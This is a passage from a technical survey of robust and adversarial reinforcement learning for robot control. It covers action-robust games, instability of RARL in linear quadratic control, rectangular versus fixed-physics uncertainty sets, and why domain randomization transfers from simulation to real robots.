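In the *probabilistic* version, the adversary chooses the action with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the *noisy* version, the system executes a blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$ of the policy's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden shove and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

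The probabilistic version is easier to solve because the players' choices don't interact within a step. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action with the game continuing afterwards, the value of a state is

$$(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a).$$

Each player can optimize its own term, so neither needs to randomize. Tessler and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to a robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set. They also prove convergence for an algorithm that repeatedly finds the best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward its most damaging response. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial value could take about 4,600 rounds.

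The uncertainty set contains only transitions that the robot's own actions could produce. In the earlier example, crossing the polished floor is worth 8.1 and taking the carpet 7.2. An adversary that takes over 20 percent of the time can at worst send the robot over the carpet, so choosing to cross is still worth $0.8 \times 8.1 + 0.2 \times 7.2 = 7.92$, more than taking the carpet. The robot crosses however slippery the real floor is, because the adversary can only choose among the robot's actions, and none of them makes the floor more slippery.

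In the noisy version, which the convergence proof doesn't cover, the policy may have to randomize. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the reward is the square of the executed action, and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the policy always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the policy chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary's action can't depend on which one was chosen, and the expected reward is at least 0.81.

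For the experiments, Tessler and colleagues replaced the exact steps with neural networks and gradient updates, and described the result as a heuristic. Both networks were deterministic, which is suboptimal in the noisy version. They tuned both methods on Hopper and chose $\alpha = 0.1$ for each. In most of the simulated tasks, both versions beat ordinary training, whether or not the robot's mass changed. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task. In its own comparisons, *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found that the probabilistic version lacked robustness.

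In the probabilistic game, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't affect the value, so in theory it should not matter which player gets more updates. But in one experiment, giving the adversary more updates than the policy lowered performance. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the policy received too few updates in the same training time, or that a quickly converging adversary pulled the policy toward a poor solution.

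### A one-variable system that training destabilizes

Zhang, Hu and Başar studied RARL in linear quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the equilibrium is known. Their example has a single state $x_t$, a control $u_t$ and a disturbance $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2.$$

The controller minimizes the total cost and the adversary maximizes it, paying 2.0736 for each unit of squared disturbance (an attenuation level of 1.44). Both respond in proportion to the state, with $u_t = -Kx_t$ and $w_t = -Lx_t$, so each step multiplies the state by

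$$a = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.$$

If $|a| < 1$, the system is stable and the total cost from a starting state of 1 is $(1 + K^2 - 2.0736L^2)/(1-a^2)$. At the equilibrium, $K^* = -5.4957$ and $L^* = 0.8834$, and the cost is 34.0.

Suppose training starts at $K = -4.6$ with no disturbance. The factor $a$ is 0.63, so the system is stable, and the cost is 36.7. The adversary then trains against this fixed controller. At $L = 2$ the factor is 0.93 and the cost is 103. At $L = 2.4$ the factor is 0.99 and the cost is 513. As $L$ approaches 2.467, the cost grows without limit because the penalty on the adversary grows more slowly than the damage it does, so the adversary has no finite best response to this controller. When Zhang, Hu and Başar ran the procedure, the adversary moved straight into the unstable region, even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

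Starting with a better controller avoids this failure but not a second one. At $K = -6.6$, the adversary does have a best response, $L = -2.56$, which raises the cost from 48.1 to 54.1. In the experiment, the adversary reached it within its 100 updates. The procedure then freezes the adversary and updates the controller 100 times. The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows the controller as it lowers its cost against the frozen adversary.

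| Controller $K$ | Factor $a$ with the frozen adversary | Cost | Factor $a$ with no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | 54.1 | −0.27 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | −0.8 | 1.13 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −53.7 | 1.35 |

The frozen adversary's penalty, which is subtracted from the controller's cost, stays at about 13.6 per unit of squared state whatever the controller does. Once $K$ rises above about −3.55, the penalty exceeds the controller's own cost, so letting the state grow improves the controller's objective. By then the system also depends on the adversary's disturbance for stability. At $K = -3$, the state would grow by 35 percent per step without it. The updates continue past this point until the system is unstable even with the disturbance.

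### Robust stability and the double loop

The two starting controllers differ in a property that Zhang, Hu and Başar call *robust stability*. For a general linear system with matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and cost weights $Q$, $R^u$ and $R^w$, the controller $K$ must stabilize the undisturbed system, and the equation

$$P = Q + K^\top R^u K + (A-BK)^\top\big[P + PC(R^w - C^\top P C)^{-1}C^\top P\big](A-BK)$$

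must have a positive semidefinite solution with $R^w - C^\top P C$ positive definite. The solution $P$ gives the cost under the worst disturbance, and the last condition ensures that a larger disturbance eventually costs the adversary more than it gains.

An equivalent test is that the $H_\infty$ norm, the largest ratio of output to price-weighted disturbance, must be below 1. In the one-variable system it is

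$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1.44\,\big(1-|2.7+0.45K|\big)}.$$

At $K = -4.6$ the norm is 1.33 and its square is 1.76, so the adversary can cause up to 1.76 units of cost for each unit of penalty it incurs, and it can keep gaining by making the disturbance larger. At $K = -6.6$ the norm is 0.95, and any disturbance incurs more penalty than the cost it causes. Controllers with $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilize the undisturbed system, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stable.

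Zhang, Hu and Başar avoid both failures with a double loop. The inner loop trains the adversary until it reaches its best response $L(K)$ to the current controller. The outer loop then takes a single step to improve the controller, and the process repeats. Both loops use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how widely the state varies. Each controller step lowers the worst-case cost because the adversary is already at its best response, whereas in the failed run the controller was adapting to an outdated adversary.

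If the first controller is robustly stable and the steps are small enough, every later controller is provably robustly stable too. The controllers converge to the equilibrium at a rate of $O(1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of outer steps. These guarantees assume exact gradients and an exact inner solution.

If the initial controller is stable but not robustly stable, the designer can adjust it to lower its $H_\infty$ norm before adversarial training. Zhang, Hu and Başar did this starting from $K = -4.6$ until the norm fell below 1. After that, even updating the two players one step at a time converged. In their other simulations, simultaneous updates usually worked from robustly stable starting points, but some schemes with several adversary steps per round failed even from such points.

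The equilibrium controller offers only a modest benefit in this example. The ordinary optimal controller, which ignores disturbances, is at about $K = -5.20$ and is already robustly stable. Its worst-case cost is 35.5, compared with 34.0 for the equilibrium controller, and its cost without disturbances is 32.2, compared with 32.9. Starting from the ordinary controller would also have avoided the first failure.

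Zhang, Zhang and colleagues extended the double loop to learning from sampled runs of fixed length. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target accuracy, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about 32 times as many samples. In ordinary linear quadratic control, the number grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 4 times as many. They also constructed cases in which alternating updates diverge even with infinitesimal steps.

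### From linear systems to neural networks

NeurIPS published Zhang, Hu and Başar's paper in 2020 and released its reviews alongside it. One referee objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, and another wrote that linear quadratic control is almost never used. The failures are still relevant to RARL, because a method that breaks down on such a simple system can't have a general guarantee. The convergence theorem is harder to extend beyond such systems.

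Under standard conditions, any point in the linear problem where both gradients vanish is the equilibrium, even though the problem is neither convex for the controller nor concave for the adversary. Nobody has shown this for neural network policies, so training them could settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. The theorem also needs a robustly stable starting point, and a walking robot with a randomly initialized network falls over even without an adversary. Starting with a weak adversary may help. In the linear example, raising the penalty on the adversary from 2.07 to above 3.64 makes the controller at $K = -4.6$ robustly stable.

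The second failure would take a different form in RARL. RARL limits the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so the policy can't gain reward from penalties on the adversary. But a policy trained for a long time against a frozen adversary may still learn to rely on that adversary's pushes.

The theorem and the experiments also support opposite training schedules. The double loop trains the adversary to convergence before every policy step. Tessler and colleagues chose ten policy steps per adversary step for the probabilistic version and found that a stronger adversary worsened the results. One explanation is that a linear controller gets a usable gradient from any stable run, while a robot learns little about walking if the adversary keeps knocking it over.

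### Repairs

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found evidence for this explanation. In standard adversarial training on a simulated walker, many of the states the robot visited were failures, with the torso low and tilted and almost no forward speed. Their method, RACER, lowers the adversary's reward in states that the designer has marked as risky, which discourages it from attacking a robot that is already falling. On the walker, training this way gave higher and steadier returns than training against an adversary that ignored risk, while strengthening the attacks in risky states made training much less stable. But RACER's adversary no longer minimizes the policy's return, so the policy at an equilibrium of the new game need not be the best one against the worst disturbance.

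RACER also addresses underestimation in the value estimates. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one is then much too low. RACER penalizes the squared difference between them, scaled by the typical size of the values.

An earlier method by the same group uses more critics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, average the estimates of several critics and add a bonus proportional to their disagreement, which encourages exploration and shrinks as training goes on. They tested it by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. The average returns over five training runs were:

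| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| MixedNE-LD (noisy gradient steps) | 0 | 233 | 15 | 227 |
| CAT (gradually stronger adversary) | 0 | 229 | 10 | 193 |
| QARL (gradually more rational adversary) | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

UACER's lead is large on the first three tasks, but on Cheetah it is smaller than the variation between runs. A trained adversary may miss the worst attack, so these returns are upper bounds on the worst-case return.

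The same experiments raise doubts about how much of the instability comes from the adversary. Wu and colleagues measured the average percentage drop in performance from one evaluation to the next during training. The drop was 56 percent on Cartpole and 30 percent on Hopper for RARL, compared with 61 and 33 percent for soft actor-critic, which had no adversary. On Walker and Cheetah, RARL was slightly less stable than soft actor-critic. The variation between runs was large.

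UACER's theory doesn't prove that training converges. Its theorem assumes that every critic is correct on average, and its proof treats the average of a few such critics as exactly correct. The paper also states that UACER inherits convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL, but RARL has no such guarantee.

Other repairs change the optimization itself. The extragradient method, for example, takes a trial step for both players, computes the gradients there, and uses them to update both players from their original positions. In the game $xy$ with steps of size 0.1, this multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 0.995 per step, compared with 1.005 for simultaneous updates. Wu and colleagues also describe a method by Yu and coauthors for linear quadratic games, which speeds up convergence by adapting its steps to the shape of the set of permitted parameters. As the one-variable example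 shows, a single step outside that set can leave the game without a finite value.

Another method, DI-CARL, trains under a limit on the $L_2$ gain, the ratio of output to disturbance. This brings the original $H_\infty$ requirement back into adversarial training, much as keeping the norm below 1 protects the linear controller.

A last group of methods trains the policy to account for the adversary's response. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) treats one player as a leader who anticipates the other's reaction, and regularizes the adversary so that the difficulty rises gradually. The method outperformed both robust and ordinary baselines, though on only two tasks. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to disturbed actions, using policy updates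 that account for the optimal adversary. The double loop has the same aim, but computing an optimal adversary for a neural network policy is a full reinforcement learning problem. Training against a partly trained adversary gives no guarantee against a better one.

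## Fixed unknown physics versus an adversary that varies by state

RARL's adversary chooses a new push at every step. A rectangular uncertainty set lets friction differ from state to state, although a real floor has one coefficient. Guarding against combinations of conditions that no single robot could meet can make a policy choose worse actions.

### A job with two steps

Suppose a robot has to drag a crate up a ramp and then slide it across a floor. The designer knows that the ramp and the floor have the same friction, but not whether it is high or low. If it is high, the robot gets a reward of 1 for climbing the ramp, but the crate sticks on the floor and the reward there is 0. If it is low, the reward is 0 on the ramp and 1 on the floor. The total reward is 1 in both cases.

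An adversary that can choose the friction separately in each state picks low friction on the ramp and high friction on the floor, so the job gives a reward of 0. If an easier job always gave a reward of 0.6, a robot using the rectangular calculation would choose that job. It would then get 0.4 less than it could on either of the surfaces that might actually be there.

The loss occurs because the worst friction differs between the two states. If one friction value is the worst for every action in every state, the robust update selects that value everywhere, and the rectangular solution is also correct for fixed friction. This is probably true of the polished floor, since less grip rarely helps a walking robot. A designer can check by recording which parameter attains the inner minimum for each state and action.

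### When the static and dynamic problems agree

The adversary picks one model for the whole episode in the *static* problem and can pick a new one at every step in the *dynamic* problem. Iyengar showed in 2005 that the two problems have the same value if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the agent uses a memoryless policy. Once that policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the distributions over next states. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal memoryless policy, so the adversary gains nothing by treating two visits to the same state differently. It can play optimally with one fixed distribution for each state and action, and rectangularity guarantees that these distributions together form a model in the set.

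Iyengar's result shows that an adversary who can already vary the dynamics across states gains nothing from also varying them over time. Its static model can still have low friction on the ramp and high friction on the floor, so it does not show that a single unknown friction coefficient is as harmful as a changing one.

Grand-Clément gives an example in which the two values differ. There are two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One model always leads to the first state, the other always leads to the second, and the set also contains their mixtures. An adversary that alternates between the two models changes the state at every step, so the return is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an adversary that must keep one model can lower the return only to 4.99, which it does by choosing a nearly equal mixture.

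Grand-Clément also proves that, for a policy without memory, the dynamic worst case over a non-rectangular set equals the static worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. That larger set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the adversary sees the current state and action before it chooses, and $s$-rectangular if it sees the state but not the action. A designer who specifies a single friction coefficient but trains against an adversary that can change it at every step has therefore in effect chosen a rectangular set.

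*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that non-rectangular sets have no contracting robust Bellman update. An update that minimizes over friction in each state still converges, but to the dynamic value, which is 0 for the crate job instead of 1.

If the physics is fixed, the agent can also learn about it from experience. In the earlier example with two candidate dynamics, memory raised the worst-case return from 2.37 to 4.29. If the adversary can choose again at every visit, the first outcome doesn't help the agent predict later ones, and the best worst-case return falls back to 2.37. Training against a changing adversary therefore doesn't reward a policy for identifying the physics.

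When the agent may use memory, the static and dynamic values still agree for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and for convex $s$-rectangular sets. Outside these cases, the static problem is usually more realistic, but finding the best policy with memory can be NP-hard even with two candidate models.

### What fixed-physics tests can confirm

Many of the experiments described so far changed a robot's mass or friction once and then held it constant. The baseline tests in the RRLS benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues also keep the physical parameters fixed. The benchmark's uncertainty sets consist of one to three of these parameters and are not rectangular. In one task, the mass of a humanoid's torso ranges from 0.1 to 16. A fully dynamic adversary could set the mass to 0.1 at one step and 16 at the next.

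A rectangular guarantee still holds in a fixed-physics test if the uncertainty set contains every tested model, but the theorem no longer shows that the policy is best. In the crate example, the easier job has the best rectangular worst case but the lower return in every fixed-friction test.

A good test score also doesn't confirm the theorem. The score on the crate job is 1 at both friction values, although its rectangular worst case is 0. If a method with a rectangular guarantee outperforms other methods on fixed changes of mass, the guarantee alone can't explain why.

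### A budget of deviations

One way to reduce the caution is to limit how often the adversary can act. Shie Mannor and coauthors proposed such a *coupled* uncertainty set in 2012 under the name "lightning does not strike twice". The dynamics normally follow the nominal model $P_0$, and the adversary can replace them with another distribution from a rectangular set at most $k$ times in a run. In the version that Grand-Clément describes, both players know how many deviations remain, which turns the problem into a turn-based game. If $v_j(s)$ is the value with $j$ deviations left, then for $j \ge 1$

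$$v_j(s) = \max_a \min\Big\{ \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v_j(s')\big],\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v_{j-1}(s')\big] \Big\},$$

and $v_0$ is the ordinary optimal value. The solution is exact for this set, and the table of values has $k+1$ entries per state instead of one.

Suppose the robot does the crate job ten times and the nominal surface has high friction. The nominal total is 10. An adversary limited to three deviations can spoil three ramps and lower the total to 7, while an unlimited adversary can lower it to 0. But if the building actually has low friction, the dynamics deviate at all 20 steps, so a budget of three doesn't cover that case. A deviation budget suits rare events, such as gusts of wind, better than a constant that the designer has measured wrongly.

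The agent also has to know how much of the budget is left. As Grand-Clément points out, an agent that sees only the resulting states generally can't tell which distribution produced them. It can be certain of a deviation only if the outcome was impossible under the nominal model.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link the states through a small number of shared distributions, called factors:

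$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w_i(s')$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, nonnegative and sum to one, while each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states. When a factor changes, the dynamics change in every state that uses it. Any uncertainty set can be written in this form if there are enough factors and the choice of one can restrict the choice of others, so the general problem remains intractable. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore assume that the adversary chooses each factor independently, a condition they call *r-rectangularity*. Under this assumption, some policy without memory is optimal.

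Grand-Clément proves that, if rewards do not depend on the next state, the factor set gives every policy without memory the same worst-case return as the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set that contains it. The coupling makes no difference because the worst choice of each factor favours the next states with the lowest values, whichever state or action uses that factor. Standard rectangular algorithms can therefore solve the problem with their usual amount of computation.

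A factor model can still produce less cautious policies than another rectangular model, but only if it allows less uncertainty for individual states and actions. For instance, a designer could pool data from many states to estimate a few factors more precisely. No r-rectangular model with such rewards can represent the crate job, because the job's fixed and rectangular worst cases differ.

If rewards do depend on the next state, the coupling matters, and computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. Memory can also help. In Grand-Clément's example with two states and one factor, the best worst-case return without memory is −3.33 at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that uses its first observed transition to guess the factor guarantees −2.66.

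Other sets behave like the simple factor model. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses factors for one group of states and $s$-rectangular uncertainty for the rest, which suits designers who believe that only some transitions are related. Grand-Clément notes that such sets have the same worst cases as their rectangular extensions, so using the extensions directly may be easier.

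### Adversaries that change slowly

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, keep the physical parameters and limit how fast they can change. If $\psi_t$ is the list of parameters at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L.$$

This describes, for example, a pendulum rod that wears down or traffic that builds up over an hour. With $L = 0$ the physics are fixed, and with a large enough $L$ the adversary is fully dynamic. In the crate job, suppose friction can range from 0 to 1, the ramp's reward equals the friction, and the floor's reward is 1 minus the friction. The worst total reward is then $1 - L$, which is 0.9 if friction can change by up to 0.1 between the two steps.

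The adversary's options now depend on the current parameters, so the value function must take both the state and $\psi$ as inputs. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the resulting Bellman update is a contraction if the agent can observe $\psi$. A finite value table grows in proportion to the number of parameter settings. A neural network needs only a few extra inputs, but a real robot seldom has a sensor for its friction coefficient.

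If the agent can't observe $\psi$, the best policy may need memory and the values may not converge. For this case, Zouitine and colleagues prove only a bound on how fast the robust objective changes over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and don't drift, the discount factor is 0.99, and the transition probabilities for each state and action change by a total of at most 0.001 per step, the bound allows the objective to change by up to 9.9 per step. No return can exceed 100, so the bound gives no information after 11 steps.

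They added the limit to RARL and to M2TD3, a 2022 method by Takumi Tanabe and coauthors in which the adversary directly picks the simulator's physical parameters. They trained on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to between 0 and 1. They set $L = 0.001$, which still let the adversary move one parameter across its full range over 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores over the five robots, scaled so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal physics, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

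| Method | Worst drifting physics | Worst fixed physics | Average over fixed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, agent sees the parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Same, agent also sees the previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Same, agent sees the parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

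The slower adversary greatly improved results under drifting physics and on average over fixed physics. It made almost no difference under the worst fixed physics, where scores varied widely between training runs and the only version with a convergence theorem scored lowest. Extra information can't hurt an optimal policy, so that version's low score probably reflects imperfect training, or a policy fitted to slow changes from typical conditions instead of to the extremes.

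### A sequence of ordinary problems

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid the step-by-step adversary altogether. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), keeps a growing list of fixed models:

1. Train an ordinary policy for the newest model on the list and estimate its action values.
2. Score each action in each state by its lowest value across all the models on the list, and let the candidate policy choose the action with the highest score.
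3. Search the whole uncertainty set for the fixed model under which the candidate does worst.
4. Stop if the candidate's return there matches its predicted score. Otherwise, add the model to the list and repeat.

With exact values, the scores can only fall as the list grows, so they converge. They may not converge to the robust value, because each model's action values in step 2 are calculated as if the agent knew it was in that model and would act optimally for it from then on.

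Suppose a robot can take a safe job with reward 0.6 or walk to a fork where one branch gives reward 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewarding branch differs between the two models. Walking to the fork has value 1 under both models, so the candidate policy walks there. At the fork, each branch has a lowest value of 0 across the two models, so the policy earns 0 under one of them whichever branch it picks. The search then returns a model already on the list, so the method makes no further progress.

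IWOCS can take less computation than robust value iteration when the inner minimum is slow to compute and a few rounds suffice, because it runs ordinary value iteration and searches for a worst model only once per round. In a small grid world where a single parameter sets the strength of the wind in three corridors, IWOCS found the worst model after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

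For simulated robots, Zouitine and colleagues trained the policies with soft actor-critic and searched for the worst physics with either a grid or an evolutionary algorithm. They split the usual budget of 4 or 5 million training steps among the successive policies. On the same scale, with M2TD3 at 1, the worst-case score over fixed physics averaged 2.04 with the grid and 1.88 with the evolutionary search. The grid version's average was raised considerably by its scores of 6.52 and 4.94 on the two versions of Hopper, and its median over all 11 tasks was 1.18. On the four-legged Ant, the grid version scored below 0.3, possibly because almost zero mass and friction made the robot's movements chaotic.

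In one humanoid task, the worst-case return rose from 56,700 to between 68,800 and 74,600 in six of ten runs. In the other four, the search immediately produced the same model and the worst-case return did not improve.

Part of IWOCS's advantage may come from factors other than its sequence of models. The competing scores came from earlier work by Tanabe and coauthors, and the domain-randomization baseline used TD3 instead of soft actor-critic. IWOCS also switched to a policy trained with domain randomization whenever none of its value estimates covered the robot's current state.

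## Why training on randomized simulators can transfer

Domain randomization, a baseline in several of the comparisons above, also keeps the physics fixed within each episode, but it chooses the physics at random instead of searching for the worst case. Before each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction and mass. The learning algorithm adjusts a single policy to raise its average return over the draws. Engineers use the method to get robustness, although a policy with a high average return can still do very badly under a particular setting of the physics. A theorem from 2021 explains part of the method's success, but only for policies with memory and for very long episodes.

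### The method in practice

Josh Tobin and coauthors gave the method its name in 2017. They varied the look of simulated images so that a neural network trained on them would also work on real ones. Xue Bin Peng and coauthors varied the dynamics in 2018, and in the same year OpenAI varied both to train a robot hand to manipulate objects. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure:

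1. Build a simulator and calibrate it against the real system.
2. Choose a range for each uncertain parameter.
3. At the start of each episode, draw the parameters at random. Run the policy and update it.
4. Put the finished policy on the real robot without further training.

In the earlier example of the robot at the polished floor, domain randomization doesn't protect against the worst case. Suppose the simulator draws a floor that the robot crosses with probability 0.95 or one that it crosses with probability 0.7, each half the time. Crossing is then worth 8.55 or 6.3, an average of 7.425, so the policy with the best average crosses. A worst-case planner would take the carpet, which is worth 7.2. The randomness doesn't affect the decision, because a single simulator with a success probability of 0.825 gives crossing the same value. When there is only one decision and no chance to learn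 from it, domain randomization is equivalent to training on the average model.

The two differ over many steps because a policy with memory can learn about the fixed physics as it acts, as in the earlier example with two candidate dynamics.

### The simulator as a latent MDP

Chen and colleagues model the randomized simulator as a *latent MDP*, a set of $M$ MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. Each episode takes place in one of these MDPs, drawn uniformly at random, and the agent never observes which one. In the static robust problem of the previous section, an adversary chooses the MDP instead.

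An episode lasts $H$ steps without discounting. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed $H$. Write $V_i^\pi$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in model $i$ and $V_i^*$ for the best return that a policy designed for model $i$ could earn. The domain-randomized policy maximizes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M V_i^\pi$$

over all policies, including those with memory. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds this maximum exactly and that the real environment is one of the $M$ models. Their measure of success is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference $V^* - V^\pi$ in the real environment.

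Roboticists also measure the *performance gap*, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A policy that fails equally badly in both has no performance gap but a large sim-to-real gap.

### How a good average limits the loss in each model

The central step in the theory is a short lemma. Suppose some policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most $C$ in every model, compared with the best policy for that model. Then the domain-randomized policy loses at most $MC$ in any one model. Its average return is at least that of $\hat\pi$, so

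$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \big(V_i^* - V_i^{\mathrm{DR}}\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \big(V_i^* - V_i^{\hat\pi}\big) \;\le\; C.$$

No policy can beat the optimum in any model, so every term on the left is at least zero. Each term is therefore at most the whole sum, which is at most $MC$.

An average-return objective therefore limits the worst loss, but the limit grows with the number of models. The worst loss can come close to this limit, so the factor $M$ is not just slack in the proof. Suppose a careful gait loses 10 on each of ten floors, while a fast gait loses nothing on nine of them and 99 on the tenth. Domain randomization selects the fast gait because its average loss is 9.9, but its loss on the tenth floor is almost the lemma's limit of $10 \times 10$.

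Imperfect training can also cause a larger loss in the real environment than in the simulators. If the trained policy's average return falls short of the maximum by $\eta$, the same argument limits the real loss to $M(C+\eta)$. With ten models, an average shortfall of 1 percent of the maximum return can mean an extra loss of 10 percent in the real environment.

### Strategies that lose little in every model

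To apply the lemma, Chen and colleagues only need to show that there exists a policy that loses little whichever model is real, and nobody has to train or deploy it. They construct such a policy for each of two cases.

In the first case, the models are easy to tell apart. For any two of them, there is a state and action for which the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at least $\delta$. The policy picks two candidate models, goes to the state where these probabilities differ most, and repeatedly takes the action that distinguishes the models. It discards the model that fits the outcomes less well and repeats the process with another pair until one model remains. It then follows the best policy for that model.

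The policy needs a number of trials proportional to $1/\delta^4$, apart from logarithmic factors, for each of up to $M-1$ comparisons. Before each trial it has to reach the right state without knowing which model's route will take it there, so it tries the routes one after another. Let $D$ be the *diameter*, a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other in any of the models. Each trip then takes on the order of $MD$ steps, and the lemma contributes another factor of $M$. The resulting gap grows only as the cube of $\log H$. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten this to

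$$O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(S/\delta^2)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states.

In the second case, some models may be too similar to distinguish. The policy starts with the model that promises the highest long-run reward and acts as if it were real. It keeps comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the accumulated error over $n$ steps exceeds about $D\sqrt{n\log(MH)}$, it discards the model and turns to the next most promising one. A wrong model that survives does little harm, because its predictions of future reward have been nearly right. The total loss is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and the lemma turns this into the main bound for domain randomization:

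$$\mathrm{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$. Over a long enough episode, the cost of not knowing the physics becomes negligible.

### How long is long enough

The table gives the main bound, without its unknown constant, for ten models with a diameter of 10. The second column assumes 100 control steps per second.

| Steps in the episode | Duration | Bound as a share of the maximum return |
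|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 10 seconds | 3,035% |
| $10^4$ | 100 seconds | 1,073% |
| $10^6$ | 2.8 hours | 127% |
| $10^8$ | 11.6 days | 14% |
| $10^{10}$ | 3.2 years | 1.6% |

A bound above 100 percent is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than the whole return. Robot training episodes often last around a thousand steps, and at that length the bound is about 30 times too large to guarantee anything.

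The bound for distinguishable models grows more slowly with $H$ but is much larger when $H$ is small. With 1,000 states and $\delta = 0.5$, it falls below the main bound only for episodes longer than about 30 billion steps.

Part of the loss is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy, however trained, there is a set of $M$ models and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. In the hard cases, one action among many is slightly better than the rest, and finding it takes a long time. This lower bound matches the main upper bound in its dependence on $H$, apart from the logarithm, but not in its dependence on $M$ or $D$. It requires at least 100 models. For 100 models, a diameter of 40 and a million steps, it is 6 percent of the maximum return, while the upper bound is 172 times the maximum. The worst-case gap could therefore be anywhere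 from 6 to 100 percent of the maximum return, so the bounds establish how the gap grows with time but constrain its size only loosely.

### Mistakes the robot can recover from

A finite diameter means that the robot can always return to an earlier state. Chen and colleagues note that a mechanical arm meets this condition because it can be moved back to an earlier position. The condition fails for a walking robot that falls and can't get up, and for the robot in the polished-floor example, where a fall ends all reward.

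Without this assumption, more time does not help. Suppose a robot faces ten one-way doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 at every step, and the others lead to rooms where it earns nothing. The rewarding door is different in each of the ten models. The robot learns whether it chose correctly only after it can no longer change its choice. However it chooses a door, it loses 90 percent of the return on average over the models.

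The guarantee therefore covers tasks in which the robot can experiment at acceptable risk, but many engineers use robust methods because their robot can't. *SPiDR* (2025) describes a related problem with safety constraints. Training that keeps the *average* safety cost over randomized simulators within a limit does not guarantee safety in the real environment. For example, a robot that never falls on nine simulated floors and falls half the time on a tenth has an average fall rate of 5 percent. It meets a 5 percent limit even if the real floor matches the tenth.

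### Continuous parameters

A friction coefficient can take infinitely many values, so the probability of drawing exactly the real one is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore extend the lemma to models *near* the real one. Let $\nu_\epsilon$ be the probability that a random draw lands within distance $\epsilon$ of the real environment. If the trained policy's return changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance there, the gap is at most

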